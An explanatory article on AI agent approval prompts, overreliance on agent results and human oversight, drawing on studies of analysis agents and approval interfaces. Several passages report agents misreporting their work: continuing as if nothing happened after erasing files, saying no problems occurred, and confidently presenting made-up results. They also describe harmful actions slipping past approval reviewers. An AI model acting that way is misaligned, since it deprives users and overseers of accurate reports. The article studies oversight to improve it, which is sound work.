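# Do approval prompts for AI agents make people trust the agents' results too much?

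## What an approval prompt asks, and what overtrust means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions with software tools. For a single request it may search files, run scripts, edit code and send messages, and a long task can take dozens of steps. Some steps can destroy or expose data, so many agent products can show an approval prompt, a request that stops the agent until a person allows or denies a specific action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them included approval during the run.

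A user who approves an agent's action decides only that the action may go ahead, not that the agent's final answer is right. These two judgments are easy to confuse because the same person often makes both in the same window. Someone who has approved every step may feel that they have checked the result too, which could lead them to accept a wrong one.

### How an agent works through a task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request for the program to perform one action, such as listing the files in a folder. The program executes the call, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model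 writes the user a message with no tool call in it, which can come after hundreds of calls.

Anthropic gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file of login code. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the code and the tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program would normally stop three times for approval, before each test run and before the edit. None of those prompts concerns the agent's final claim that it fixed the bug, which could be false even if every command was safe to run.

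When a tool call needs approval, the program described in OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the pending request with a saved copy of the run. A person or an automatic policy approves or rejects the request, and the same run resumes from the saved copy. After a denial in Anthropic's system, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

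### Where a person can step in

A person can first step in at plan approval, when they agree to a list of intended steps before the agent runs any of them. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent explores the files and writes a proposal, and edits normally stay blocked until the user agrees. The user can approve the plan and let the work proceed without routine prompts, approve it but review each edit, or ask for changes. The user can judge from the plan whether the method sounds sensible, but not whether the agent will follow it.

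The approval prompt proper comes next and covers a single action. In the design for personal agents in *SemaClaw* (2026), the prompt shows the tool's name, the proposed arguments (the exact inputs, such as a command or a file path) and a rationale. Other products show less. Wang and colleagues describe prompts that amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, prompts that print the raw command, and prompts for file edits that show each changed line. Some products offer only yes or no, many add an "always allow" option that covers similar actions later, and a few let the person change the arguments before the action runs.

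All of these are ways of granting authorisation, which is permission for an action to take place. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes permission mechanisms as governing which actions an agent may perform on a user's behalf. Validation, by contrast, is a check that the inputs, method, execution and interpretation support the stated result. A person who allows a script to run cannot have validated its output, because no output exists yet. Approved work can still contain errors, from the choice of data to the reading of the final number.

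The last opportunity to check an agent's work comes with the finished result. For a coding agent, this may be a pull request, a set of changes that someone reviews before adding them to a project. For an analysis, it is a figure, a chart or a conclusion. In the usual pattern described in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent makes its change, runs the tests and hands the work back, and the user then checks it. OpenAI's guide also separates approvals for sensitive actions from automatic checks on the final output.

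People now answer fewer prompts about single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August a second model, a classifier, would review actions in place of the user by default on most subscription plans. The company has since extended that default to interactive sessions on every plan. Users can still choose manual approval, and the program returns to it if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's Codex lets users send eligible prompts to a reviewer agent, but the user remains the default reviewer. These automatic reviewers decide whether to allow an action. Anthropic's classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request or appear to follow hostile instructions in something the agent has read, but a script it allows can still compute the wrong number.

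### Belief and behaviour

Trust is a person's belief that the agent or its result is right. Reliance is what the person does with the result, such as accepting, changing or rejecting it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treating trust as a psychological state and overreliance as behaviour. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) instead combines belief and action, defining reliance as how much a person "trusts (and potentially acts on)" a model's output.

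Trust and reliance do not always match. An analyst who doubts a figure may still put it in a report because the deadline is an hour away. Another may feel sure of a figure but recompute it because her employer requires a second calculation. In *Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review, Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. But Ibrahim and colleagues list other influences on reliance, including saving time and reducing workload. Researchers therefore cannot use a questionnaire about trust in place of counting the errors people accept.

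Overtrust means trusting an agent's results more than their correctness warrants. If someone thinks each result in a set has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and only 80 per cent are right, that person overtrusts the results by 15 percentage points. Overreliance is the corresponding failure in behaviour, which is accepting a wrong result.

Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) define calibrated trust as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. By that definition, a person who correctly expects an agent to be right 80 per cent of the time has calibrated trust, even if they have no idea which results are wrong. That doesn't much help someone reviewing a single analysis. A stricter definition is more useful for reviewing results, in which a person trusts the results that are right and distrusts those that are wrong.

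Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not detect it, from errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction. An analyst makes an error of omission if she overlooks a missing month of sales because the agent's report doesn't mention it, and an error of commission if she drops a profitable product because the report wrongly shows a loss. Automation bias is one possible explanation of overreliance, not another name for it, since people also accept wrong results because they lack the skill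 to spot the mistake or would have made it themselves.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

The usual measures are two fractions. The overreliance rate is the number of wrong results a person accepts, divided by all the wrong results they review. The underreliance rate is the number of right results the person rejects, divided by all the right results they review. Suppose an agent produces 100 results, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and four reviewers go through them:

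| Reviewer | Right results accepted (of 80) | Wrong results accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| Checks the work | 72 | 5 | 25% | 10% |

A reviewer who rejects every result shows no overreliance but is useless, because they also reject the correct results. This reviewer would still rank first if we measured only the share of wrong results accepted.

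Simpler measures fail as well. The random reviewer accepts 80 results and the one who checks accepts 77, so their acceptance rates barely differ. The share of correct decisions separates them better, at 68 per cent for guessing and 87 per cent for checking, but a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it scores 80 per cent, simply because 80 per cent of the agent's results are correct.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and found both a broad definition, following incorrect advice, and stricter measures that record the person's own answer before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the stricter approach, counting only people who began with a correct answer, saw wrong advice and switched. It excludes people who were wrong at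 the start and stayed wrong, since the advice may have had no effect.

The strict version suits a quiz better than an agent's work, because it requires a person's own first answer, and people usually hand over an analysis to avoid doing it themselves. The broad rate is the workable one here, although it includes some errors that people would have made unaided. It also requires answers that are clearly right or wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output is often only partly correct. Researchers can avoid this problem with a planted error, a known mistake that they insert to see whether reviewers catch it.

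### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Discussions of approval prompts tend to confuse three claims: that people approve harmful or unwanted actions, that people accept wrong results, and that approving an action causes people to accept more wrong results. Actions and results can go wrong independently. An agent may calculate a correct average and then delete the source table. It may also run a harmless script, which the user was right to allow, and report a wrong average.

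To show that people approve harmful actions, researchers need to know in advance which requests are harmful. They mix harmful requests with harmless ones and count how many of each people allow. They need both counts because a person who denies everything approves nothing harmful. A high approval rate in ordinary use proves little by itself, because people should approve nearly all requests if nearly all are fine. A study that mixes requests this way need not include a finished result, so it doesn't establish how the same people would judge one.

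To show that people accept wrong results, researchers need finished results that they know to be right or wrong, and reviewers who do not know which are which. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used this kind of design to study chatbots. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen, and the chatbot's answer was wrong for three of them, chosen at random. The same question came with a right answer for some participants and a wrong answer for others, so the difficulty of the questions did not distort the comparison between right and wrong answers. Participants did not approve any actions, so this design can measure overreliance but cannot link it to approval.

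The causal claim needs a comparison between approval and automatic execution. Researchers assign people at random to approve a run or to have the same run go ahead without asking them, then give both groups the same finished results, planted errors included. The effect of approval on overreliance is

*share of wrong results accepted after approval − share of wrong results accepted after automatic execution.*

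To measure the effect of approval, researchers need to compare people who approved a run with people whose runs went ahead automatically. Suppose the people who approved accept 12 of 20 wrong results. If the other group also accepts 12, both groups overrely on the results, but approval made no difference. If the other group accepts 8, approval raised overreliance from 40 to 60 per cent, and if it accepts 15, approval lowered overreliance from 75 to 60 per cent. Researchers also need to compare how often the groups reject right results, to tell whether approval makes people readier to accept everything, which would raise overreliance and lower underreliance, or makes them worse at telling right results from wrong ones.

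Comparing existing users who keep prompts on with those who turn them off would not isolate the effect of the prompts. Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so the work people do under manual approval probably differs from other work, and the people may differ too. Refusing a step also changes what the agent does next and perhaps what it finds, so researchers have to show every group the same finished result. Finally, prompts give people information, such as the text of a command, and reading it could change their judgement whether or not they consent to anything. To separate the effect of reading from the effect of consenting, researchers would need a third group who see the same text but have no decision to make.

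## What approving a run leaves unchecked in an analysis

Suppose a hospital researcher asks an agent whether patients do better on a new blood-pressure drug than on the old one. The data cover 200 patients, 100 on each drug, and each patient should have four readings of systolic pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The agent looks through the folder, writes a script, and asks for approval to run `python3 compare_groups.py readings.csv`. The script reads one file, writes a small table of results and sends nothing over the network, so the command is safe and the researcher is right to approve it.

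A minute later the agent reports that the new drug lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg, with a p-value of 0.008. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drugs performed the same, and researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The report is wrong, although it looks convincing, and the researcher could not have found out why from the approval prompt.

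### Where the patient analysis goes wrong

An analysis can go wrong in its inputs, its method, its execution or its interpretation. On the inputs, the prompt shows only the name of a file. Inside the script, one line drops every patient who missed a reading. That removes 20 patients, all of them on the new drug. The 80 who remain average 136 mmHg, against 140 for the 100 patients on the old drug, which gives the reported difference of 4. But the 20 missing patients averaged 148 on the readings they did have. With them back in, the average for the new drug is

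(80 × 136 + 20 × 148) / 100 = 138.4,

and the difference shrinks to 1.6 mmHg. To catch this, the researcher would need to see how many patients the script dropped from each group and how they differed from the rest. Reading the code would help only partly, because the line that drops incomplete records looks the same whether it removes one patient or twenty.

The method has a separate fault. The script uses a t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, and a plan that proposed one would have sounded sensible. But the test assumes that its observations are independent, and the script gives it 720 readings as if they came from 720 people. Four readings from one patient tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than readings from four patients. The test divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

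standard error = standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

If single readings have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, the script's standard error is 20 × √(1/320 + 1/400) = 1.5. The difference is 2.7 standard errors, which gives the p-value of 0.008. The correct calculation uses one average per patient. If those averages have a standard deviation of 16 mmHg, the standard error is 16 × √(1/80 + 1/100) = 2.4, the difference is 1.7 standard errors, and the p-value rises to about 0.10. To catch the error, the researcher would need to see the code and know that each patient supplied several readings, but the prompt shows only the script's name.

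| Analysis | Patients (new drug, old drug) | Difference | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As the agent ran it | 80, 100 | 4.0 mmHg | 0.008 |
| One average per patient | 80, 100 | 4.0 mmHg | about 0.10 |
| One average per patient, dropped patients restored | 100, 100 | 1.6 mmHg | about 0.5 |

Execution is the only part of the analysis that went well. The script ran to the end on the file it named, and the figures in the agent's report match the ones it printed. The researcher could confirm this from the log and the output, which did not exist when she answered the prompt. Confirming it would not change the conclusion, but the check is still worth making because in pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that some agents confidently reported results they had made up entirely.

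Approving the run also leaves the agent's interpretation unchecked. The agent wrote that the drug "lowers" blood pressure, which is a claim about cause. But nobody assigned the patients to the two drugs at random, so even a correct p-value would support only the statement that the groups differed. Suppose doctors mostly gave the new drug to younger people. If patients under 65 average 134 mmHg on either drug and older patients average 144, then a group with 64 younger patients out of 80 averages 136, and a group with 40 out of 100 averages 140. Age alone would produce the whole 4 mmHg difference. Neither the prompt nor the script contains anything about how patients came to be on each drug, so the researcher would need to know how the hospital collected the data.

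Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, argues that a good analyst has to understand the question, know where the data came from and judge how strong a conclusion the data justify. A command line shows a reviewer almost none of this. If the prompt displayed the whole script, a reviewer who knew what to look for would see the faulty test, so approval can sometimes catch a bad method. The reviewer would still need information from outside the code to discover the 20 lost patients or the difference in age.

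### How the choice of data escapes approval

In the patient example, the agent named its data file in the command. But an agent often chooses its data before any prompt appears, by listing folders and opening files, which many systems allow without approval.

In *From Overload to Insights*, Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026) describe deliberately choosing this arrangement for an agent they built for European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility near Hamburg where visiting scientists collect datasets that can reach petabytes. The agent searches documentation, writes analysis code and runs it on the facility's computing cluster. The team tried it in 13 one-hour sessions with staff, who brought their own analysis tasks. In the first sessions, the agent often asked for approval, even to read things that posed no risk. The team concluded that approval requests should focus on code edits and execution,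 so that people would spend their attention on critical decisions.

Requiring approval to run code but not to read files is a sensible way to limit harm. Reading a file of measurements changes nothing on the cluster, while running code there can use up shared resources or damage data. But some of the decisions that matter most for a correct analysis are about what to read. An agent that opens last year's calibration file, or one folder out of three, has already determined part of the answer, and a scientist who then approves the code may never learn that there was a choice. Asking about every read would not solve the problem. When a prompt asks to open `readings.csv`, the hospital researcher can decide whether the agent may see patient records, but she can't tell from the prompt whether those records are complete.

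Staff at the facility were willing to rely on the agent as long as it gave sources, explained its steps and let them intervene. This finding concerns trust and comes from sessions with no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the chance to intervene made anyone better at judging the results. Visiting scientists, who may know less about the facility's data, did not take part.

Mistakes in choosing data are common in tests of data-analysis agents. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for such agents, includes a case in which the agent left out two required sources while planning. It analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, so nearly a quarter of the data was missing from the rest of the analysis. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), Yan, Deng and colleagues audited 580 runs in which an existing agent had scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting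 a failure. They then built a system that checks an agent's operations against the data while it works. Among delivered answers, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent compared with the earlier agent, but errors in scope or selection fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent. A program can detect that a script combines two tables without a rule for matching their rows, but deciding whether the question called for a different table requires interpreting the question, which their system leaves to the model.

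The same pattern appears in realistic scientific work. For *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave two coding agents the data, code and text of eight neuroscience papers and asked them to convert the recordings into a common format. All 48 runs finished and produced usable files, but only 11 passed every check on the outcome. A few of the failures were harmless, such as recording a variable in seconds instead of minutes. Most of the serious mistakes were in choosing which trials and neurons to include or how to process them, and simple execution errors were rare. In one run, the agent averaged the recordings over such long time windows that much of the brain activity disappeared, yet its data scored better than the expert's version on the test of how well neural activity predicted behaviour. Newer models and a revised prompt raised the average score to 91 per cent in the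 best configuration, but some runs still contained errors.

### What a short command hides

Even when a prompt appears, the command in it may only point to the code that matters, without showing it. The clearest evidence comes from damage to files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. The reports covered 13 agent products. In 31 of them, one cause was an approval prompt that did not tell the user what the command would do.

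One of their examples is `python3 setup.py`, which developers routinely run to install software. It runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, so the prompt would look the same whether the file copied a few programs into place or deleted a folder and uploaded a password. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asked an agent to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it.

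People file reports like these because something has gone wrong, so 31 out of 290 does not estimate how often prompts mislead people in ordinary use. The reports do show how it happens, and the same mechanism applies to the hospital researcher. The faulty comparison was hidden from her inside `compare_groups.py`, just as a deletion can be hidden inside `setup.py`. Users may notice a deleted file, but a wrong average looks like any other average. In the reports that recorded when users noticed the damage, most noticed it immediately.

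A user also can't count on the agent to point out the problem. In 68 per cent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had happened. Just after erasing a file, one agent said that no problems had occurred.

### When a completed workflow gives a false conclusion

In some fields, an analysis passes through a long series of programs, and finishing without errors can look like evidence that the analysis is right. Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026) review agents that analyse biological data, such as gene sequences, in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*. They argue that successful execution shows only that a computation produced an output. The study design may still be unable to answer the question, or the conclusion may go further than the evidence.

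They illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which a researcher asks an agent to find a type of immune cell associated with a disease, using data on which genes are active in individual cells. The agent filters the cells, merges the datasets, groups similar cells, labels the groups and tests which genes differ between patients and healthy donors. Every command succeeds. The plots look plausible, the results point to inflammation, and the agent reports an immune-cell state specific to the disease.

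The finding has two problems. The laboratory processed the patients' samples in one batch and the healthy donors' samples in another, so any difference between the groups could come from the disease or from the processing. No statistical method can separate the two with these data. The agent also treated each cell as an independent observation, which is the hospital script's mistake on a larger scale. The data contain a thousand cells from each of only ten donors, so a test that counts 10,000 independent observations will find differences far too easily. Ang and colleagues say the agent should report that the design cannot support the claim about the disease, instead of making that claim or regrouping the cells until a clearer pattern appears.

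Their review also points out that the method can change after someone has approved it. When a step fails, an agent usually tries again. Fixing a misspelled file path leaves the analysis the same, but loosening a quality threshold because the output was empty, or switching to another statistical model, may change what the result means. A user who has chosen "always allow" for the script may not see either kind of change, and if the system keeps only the last successful run, the record won't show how many versions came before it. Ang and colleagues add that published studies are too inconsistent to show how often such failures occur.

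### When sound analyses disagree

Each mistake described so far has a correction that a competent statistician would accept. A harder problem arises when several reasonable analyses give different answers.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how far agents' conclusions could diverge on the same data. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria is related to body weight. For each question, they wrote two short descriptions of opposing beliefs and gave each to 20 agents. All the agents used the same model and were told to analyse the data rigorously. None was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could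 see its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. This produced 160 reports.

On all four questions, the agents' conclusions leaned towards the beliefs they had been given. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increased support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report the opposite. The gap between them was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first and diverged over the ten rounds. Two agents got almost the same small negative estimate from a simple model. One read it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them.

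To see the range of possible answers to the immigration question, the researchers added 20 agents with no assigned belief and collected every model any agent had fitted, including discarded ones. After an automatic review, 4,392 analyses remained. Of these, 71 per cent gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. The middle 95 per cent of estimates ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it. Estimates more than about 2 standard errors from zero are conventionally considered significant, so the same survey could support a significant finding in either direction. Much depended on how an analysis measured immigration. Counting the immigrants living in a country favoured negative results, while counting those arriving favoured positive ones.

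The team then asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to review 40 of the 160 reported analyses. Three reviewers checked each one for an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. They did not know that an agent had done the work or which belief it had received. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three found no such error.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing results came from methodologically sound analyses, which is somewhat stronger than their review can support. The reviewers read a structured summary of each analysis, with its sample, variables and model, but did not inspect the code or data, and they agreed with each other only weakly. Their verdicts are best read as a finding that most of the summaries contained no obvious serious fault, which is roughly what a reader of a published article could establish. In a further experiment, the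 researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries to remove any real relationship. The two sets of agents still reached opposing conclusions, though the gap was smaller, so at least some agents found patterns in noise using analyses that looked acceptable.

Bertran and colleagues told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which made it less likely that the agents were answering different versions of the question. Of 4,946 runs on three datasets, 3,303 passed an automatic audit, and estimates among them still differed in direction. The agents had chosen how to handle missing data, which other variables to adjust for and how to calculate the estimate. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while telling them to look for support made a large one. The agents in the forking-paths study needed no such instruction, possibly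 because each had 100 models to choose from.

### An error and a choice need different checks

In the patient example, counting readings as patients is an error that anyone who understands the test can spot in the code, and correcting it brings the answer closer to the truth. But after fixing that and restoring the missing patients, the researcher must still decide whether to compare each patient's average over four readings or only the last reading, taken when the drug has had longest to work. Both choices are defensible, though the first might give a difference of 1.6 mmHg and the second a difference of 5. A reviewer who sees only one of these analyses could find nothing wrong with it and would have no reason to suspect that the other gives a different answer.

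It is not always clear whether an agent's choice of method is an error. *Grading the Grader* (2026) reports a case in which an agent tested whether better-quality blades passed inspection at least 3 per cent more often. It used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, and obtained a p-value of 0.006. The code ran cleanly and passed an automatic execution check. The benchmark marked the agent wrong because the expected answer came from a two-sided test, which would double the p-value to 0.012. But the hypothesis specified a direction, which is the usual justification for a one-sided test, and both p-values are below 0.05.

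The idea of overreliance requires a clearly wrong result, so it doesn't cover someone who puts too much trust in a defensible analysis. If someone is 95 per cent sure that immigration reduces support for welfare because one competent analysis found so, she is more confident than the data can justify, given how many other competent analyses point the other way. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues calculated that the range of estimates across analyses was about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual statement of uncertainty in a single analysis. A reader who sees only that interval therefore misses most of the uncertainty.

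They propose reporting a second number, the m-value, which is the probability that another analysis without major errors would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. One human analysis of the immigration data found a negative effect 12 standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming by the usual standard. Its m-value was 0.03, so very few of the agents' analyses had produced a result that extreme. The m-value depends on which agents and instructions generate the alternative analyses, but it measures how unusual a result is among them, which a person can't learn by approving the run or even by checking the reported analysis line by line.

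### What the approval prompt is for

Approval prompts are still useful because they let a person stop an action before it does harm, and some harm is permanent. Among the file-damage reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40 per cent involved losses that the user could not reverse. A later review also cannot take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger. In 80 of the 290 reports, letting the agent act without prompts was a contributing cause. Prompts might not have prevented the damage, since some users would have approved the actions anyway, but without prompts they had no chance to refuse.

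In *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, Ahn (2026) treats approving actions and reviewing work as separate parts of a user's role, and argues that oversight should grow with what an agent can do. A laboratory agent that suggests the next experiment carries different risks from one that can buy chemicals or operate equipment, even if both reason equally well. Permissions are the natural way to manage that difference because they control what the agent can affect.

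Prompts should be judged by how well they do this job, and they can also fail at it, as the 31 uninformative ones did. In response, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has seen their actual effects, so most commands don't need approval in advance. They still keep a prompt for access to sensitive files, because reading a secret cannot be undone.

The prompt served its purpose by giving the hospital researcher the chance to refuse a script that might have overwritten the only copy of the readings or uploaded patient records to an outside server. Recalculating the p-value afterwards would not have undone either kind of damage.

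## How the information in a prompt changes what people approve

Being able to refuse an action is useful only if the prompt gives some sign of what is wrong with it, and the evidence is often several steps earlier in the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then later asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request would see no reason to refuse. Approving it would send the auditor the raw invoice data that the user wanted to withhold.

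Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which is visible in the request itself. Highlighting the recipient's name would help a reviewer catch that transfer, but not the problem with the invoices.

### When good and bad requests look the same

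A reviewer who cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one has to treat them alike. If the prompt shows only the name `report.csv`, a stricter reviewer will block more files that contain raw invoice rows, but will also block more files that contain only harmless totals.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff with a language model as the reviewer. They extended a set of test projects by Zhong and colleagues to create 102 tasks in which a routine command like `python3 setup.py` runs a tool that destroys a file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

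When the reviewing model saw only the conversation and the command, 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8 per cent of the paired safe tasks. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the model what had changed. This helped it tell dangerous tasks from safe ones. Harm fell to 7.8 per cent, and the share of safe tasks blocked fell to 1.0 per cent. Asking the model to predict the effects instead reduced harm further, to 3.9 per cent, but the model was too cautious and still blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe tasks.

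People may not read such a report as carefully as a model does. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, and a list of changed files gives only part of that information.

### Four versions of one prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how people respond to different amounts of information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval interfaces, but do not report whether the assignment was random. After two practice trials, each person decided whether to approve each of 12 requests, six of which violated the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

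The first interface showed a short description of the action, as a conventional prompt does. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also quoted the user's original instructions and listed everything the agent had done in chronological order. In the invoice case, this list included the step where the agent selected the raw rows.

The fourth interface, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, rearranged the material in the log. It put the user's instructions first, then the relevant history beside the pending action. In a short statement directly above the buttons, the reviewer could read that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer could also open the events that supported the statement. The statement didn't call the action a violation, so the reviewer still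 had to compare the action with the instruction to send totals only.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct decisions | Comprehension | Median time | Workload | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
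| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

Unsafe approvals fell at every stage, from 66 of 120 with the short description to 29 of 120 with the linked consequences. About three-quarters of that drop came when the researchers added information, before they reorganised any of it. We can't tell from the experiment which information mattered most, because the third interface introduced the user's instructions and the agent's history together. Quoting the instruction "summary totals only" beside the request might have produced much of the improvement without the log.

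People using either of the two interfaces that showed the most information took at least twice as long as those who saw the short description, and rated the work as much more demanding on a standard workload questionnaire.

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, using the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The scores improve down the table, which Hossain and colleagues describe as better calibration. But a Brier score also improves when people make more correct decisions. Someone who was right 77.5 per cent of the time and always stated 77.5 per cent confidence would score 0.174, while someone who did the same at 80.8 per cent would score 0.155. That difference of 0.019 is nearly as large as the 0.021 difference between the last two interfaces.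 So most of the improvement between those interfaces could come from better decisions, with little change in how well people knew when they were right.

These ratings concerned the decision to approve. The volunteers did not have to judge whether the agent had reconciled the invoices correctly.

### Blocking bad actions and allowing good ones

People approved fewer legitimate requests as the interfaces became more detailed, from 110 of 120 with the short description to 103 of 120 with the linked consequences. They may have become more discerning, more suspicious, or both.

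Unsafe approvals fell by 56 per cent between the first interface and the last. If people had simply refused more requests regardless of their content, legitimate approvals would have fallen by the same proportion, from 110 to about 48, which is a much larger drop than actually occurred.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, puts a number on the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart:

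*d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of legitimate requests refused).*

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who refuses both kinds of request at the same rate scores zero, however strict they are. Based on the study's pooled counts, the score is 1.26 for the short description, 1.45 for the exact arguments, 1.60 for the log and 1.77 for the linked consequences. So people appear to have become both better at telling the requests apart and more willing to refuse.

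A longer account of an agent's checks can make some AI reviewers reject more correct results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They varied how much the recommending system wrote about the checks it had supposedly made. The models could always see the evidence against each wrong recommendation, and they caught at least 99 per cent of the errors at every level of detail. But as the account grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most affected model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced these false rejections. The longer accounts had little effect on the two most advanced models, so the finding may not carry over to other reviewers, let alone to people.

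The value of a stricter prompt also depends on how common harmful requests are. Half the requests in the four-interface study were unsafe. Suppose instead that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that people approve each kind at the rates in the study:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved (of 10) | Legitimate requests refused (of 990) | Correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 5.5 | 83 | 91.2% |
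| Linked consequences | 2.4 | 140 | 85.7% |

The linked consequences would stop about three more harmful actions and block 58 more legitimate ones. The share of correct decisions would fall, although the same interface had the highest share in the study. This might still be worthwhile if each harmful action leaked a company's invoices and each wrongful refusal wasted a minute, but it would not be if the harm were easy to undo and each refusal made the agent restart a long job.

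People would probably behave differently if violations were this rare, since they may stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. The setting matters too. Anthropic reports that human reviewers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, whereas Hossain's volunteers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests on the shortest prompt.

### Does organising the evidence help?

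The most informative comparison in the study is between the last two interfaces, the log and the linked consequences, because they contain the same facts. If people make better decisions with the linked version, the reason should be how it arranges those facts. Across the first three interfaces, each new version gives the reviewer more facts, so any improvement could come from the added facts.

The arrangement also affects how much readers have to work out themselves, however. Someone reading the log has to notice that the agent selected raw rows, wrote them to `report.csv`, and is now waiting to send that file. The linked version states that connection for the reader, and the researchers made sure it was correct.

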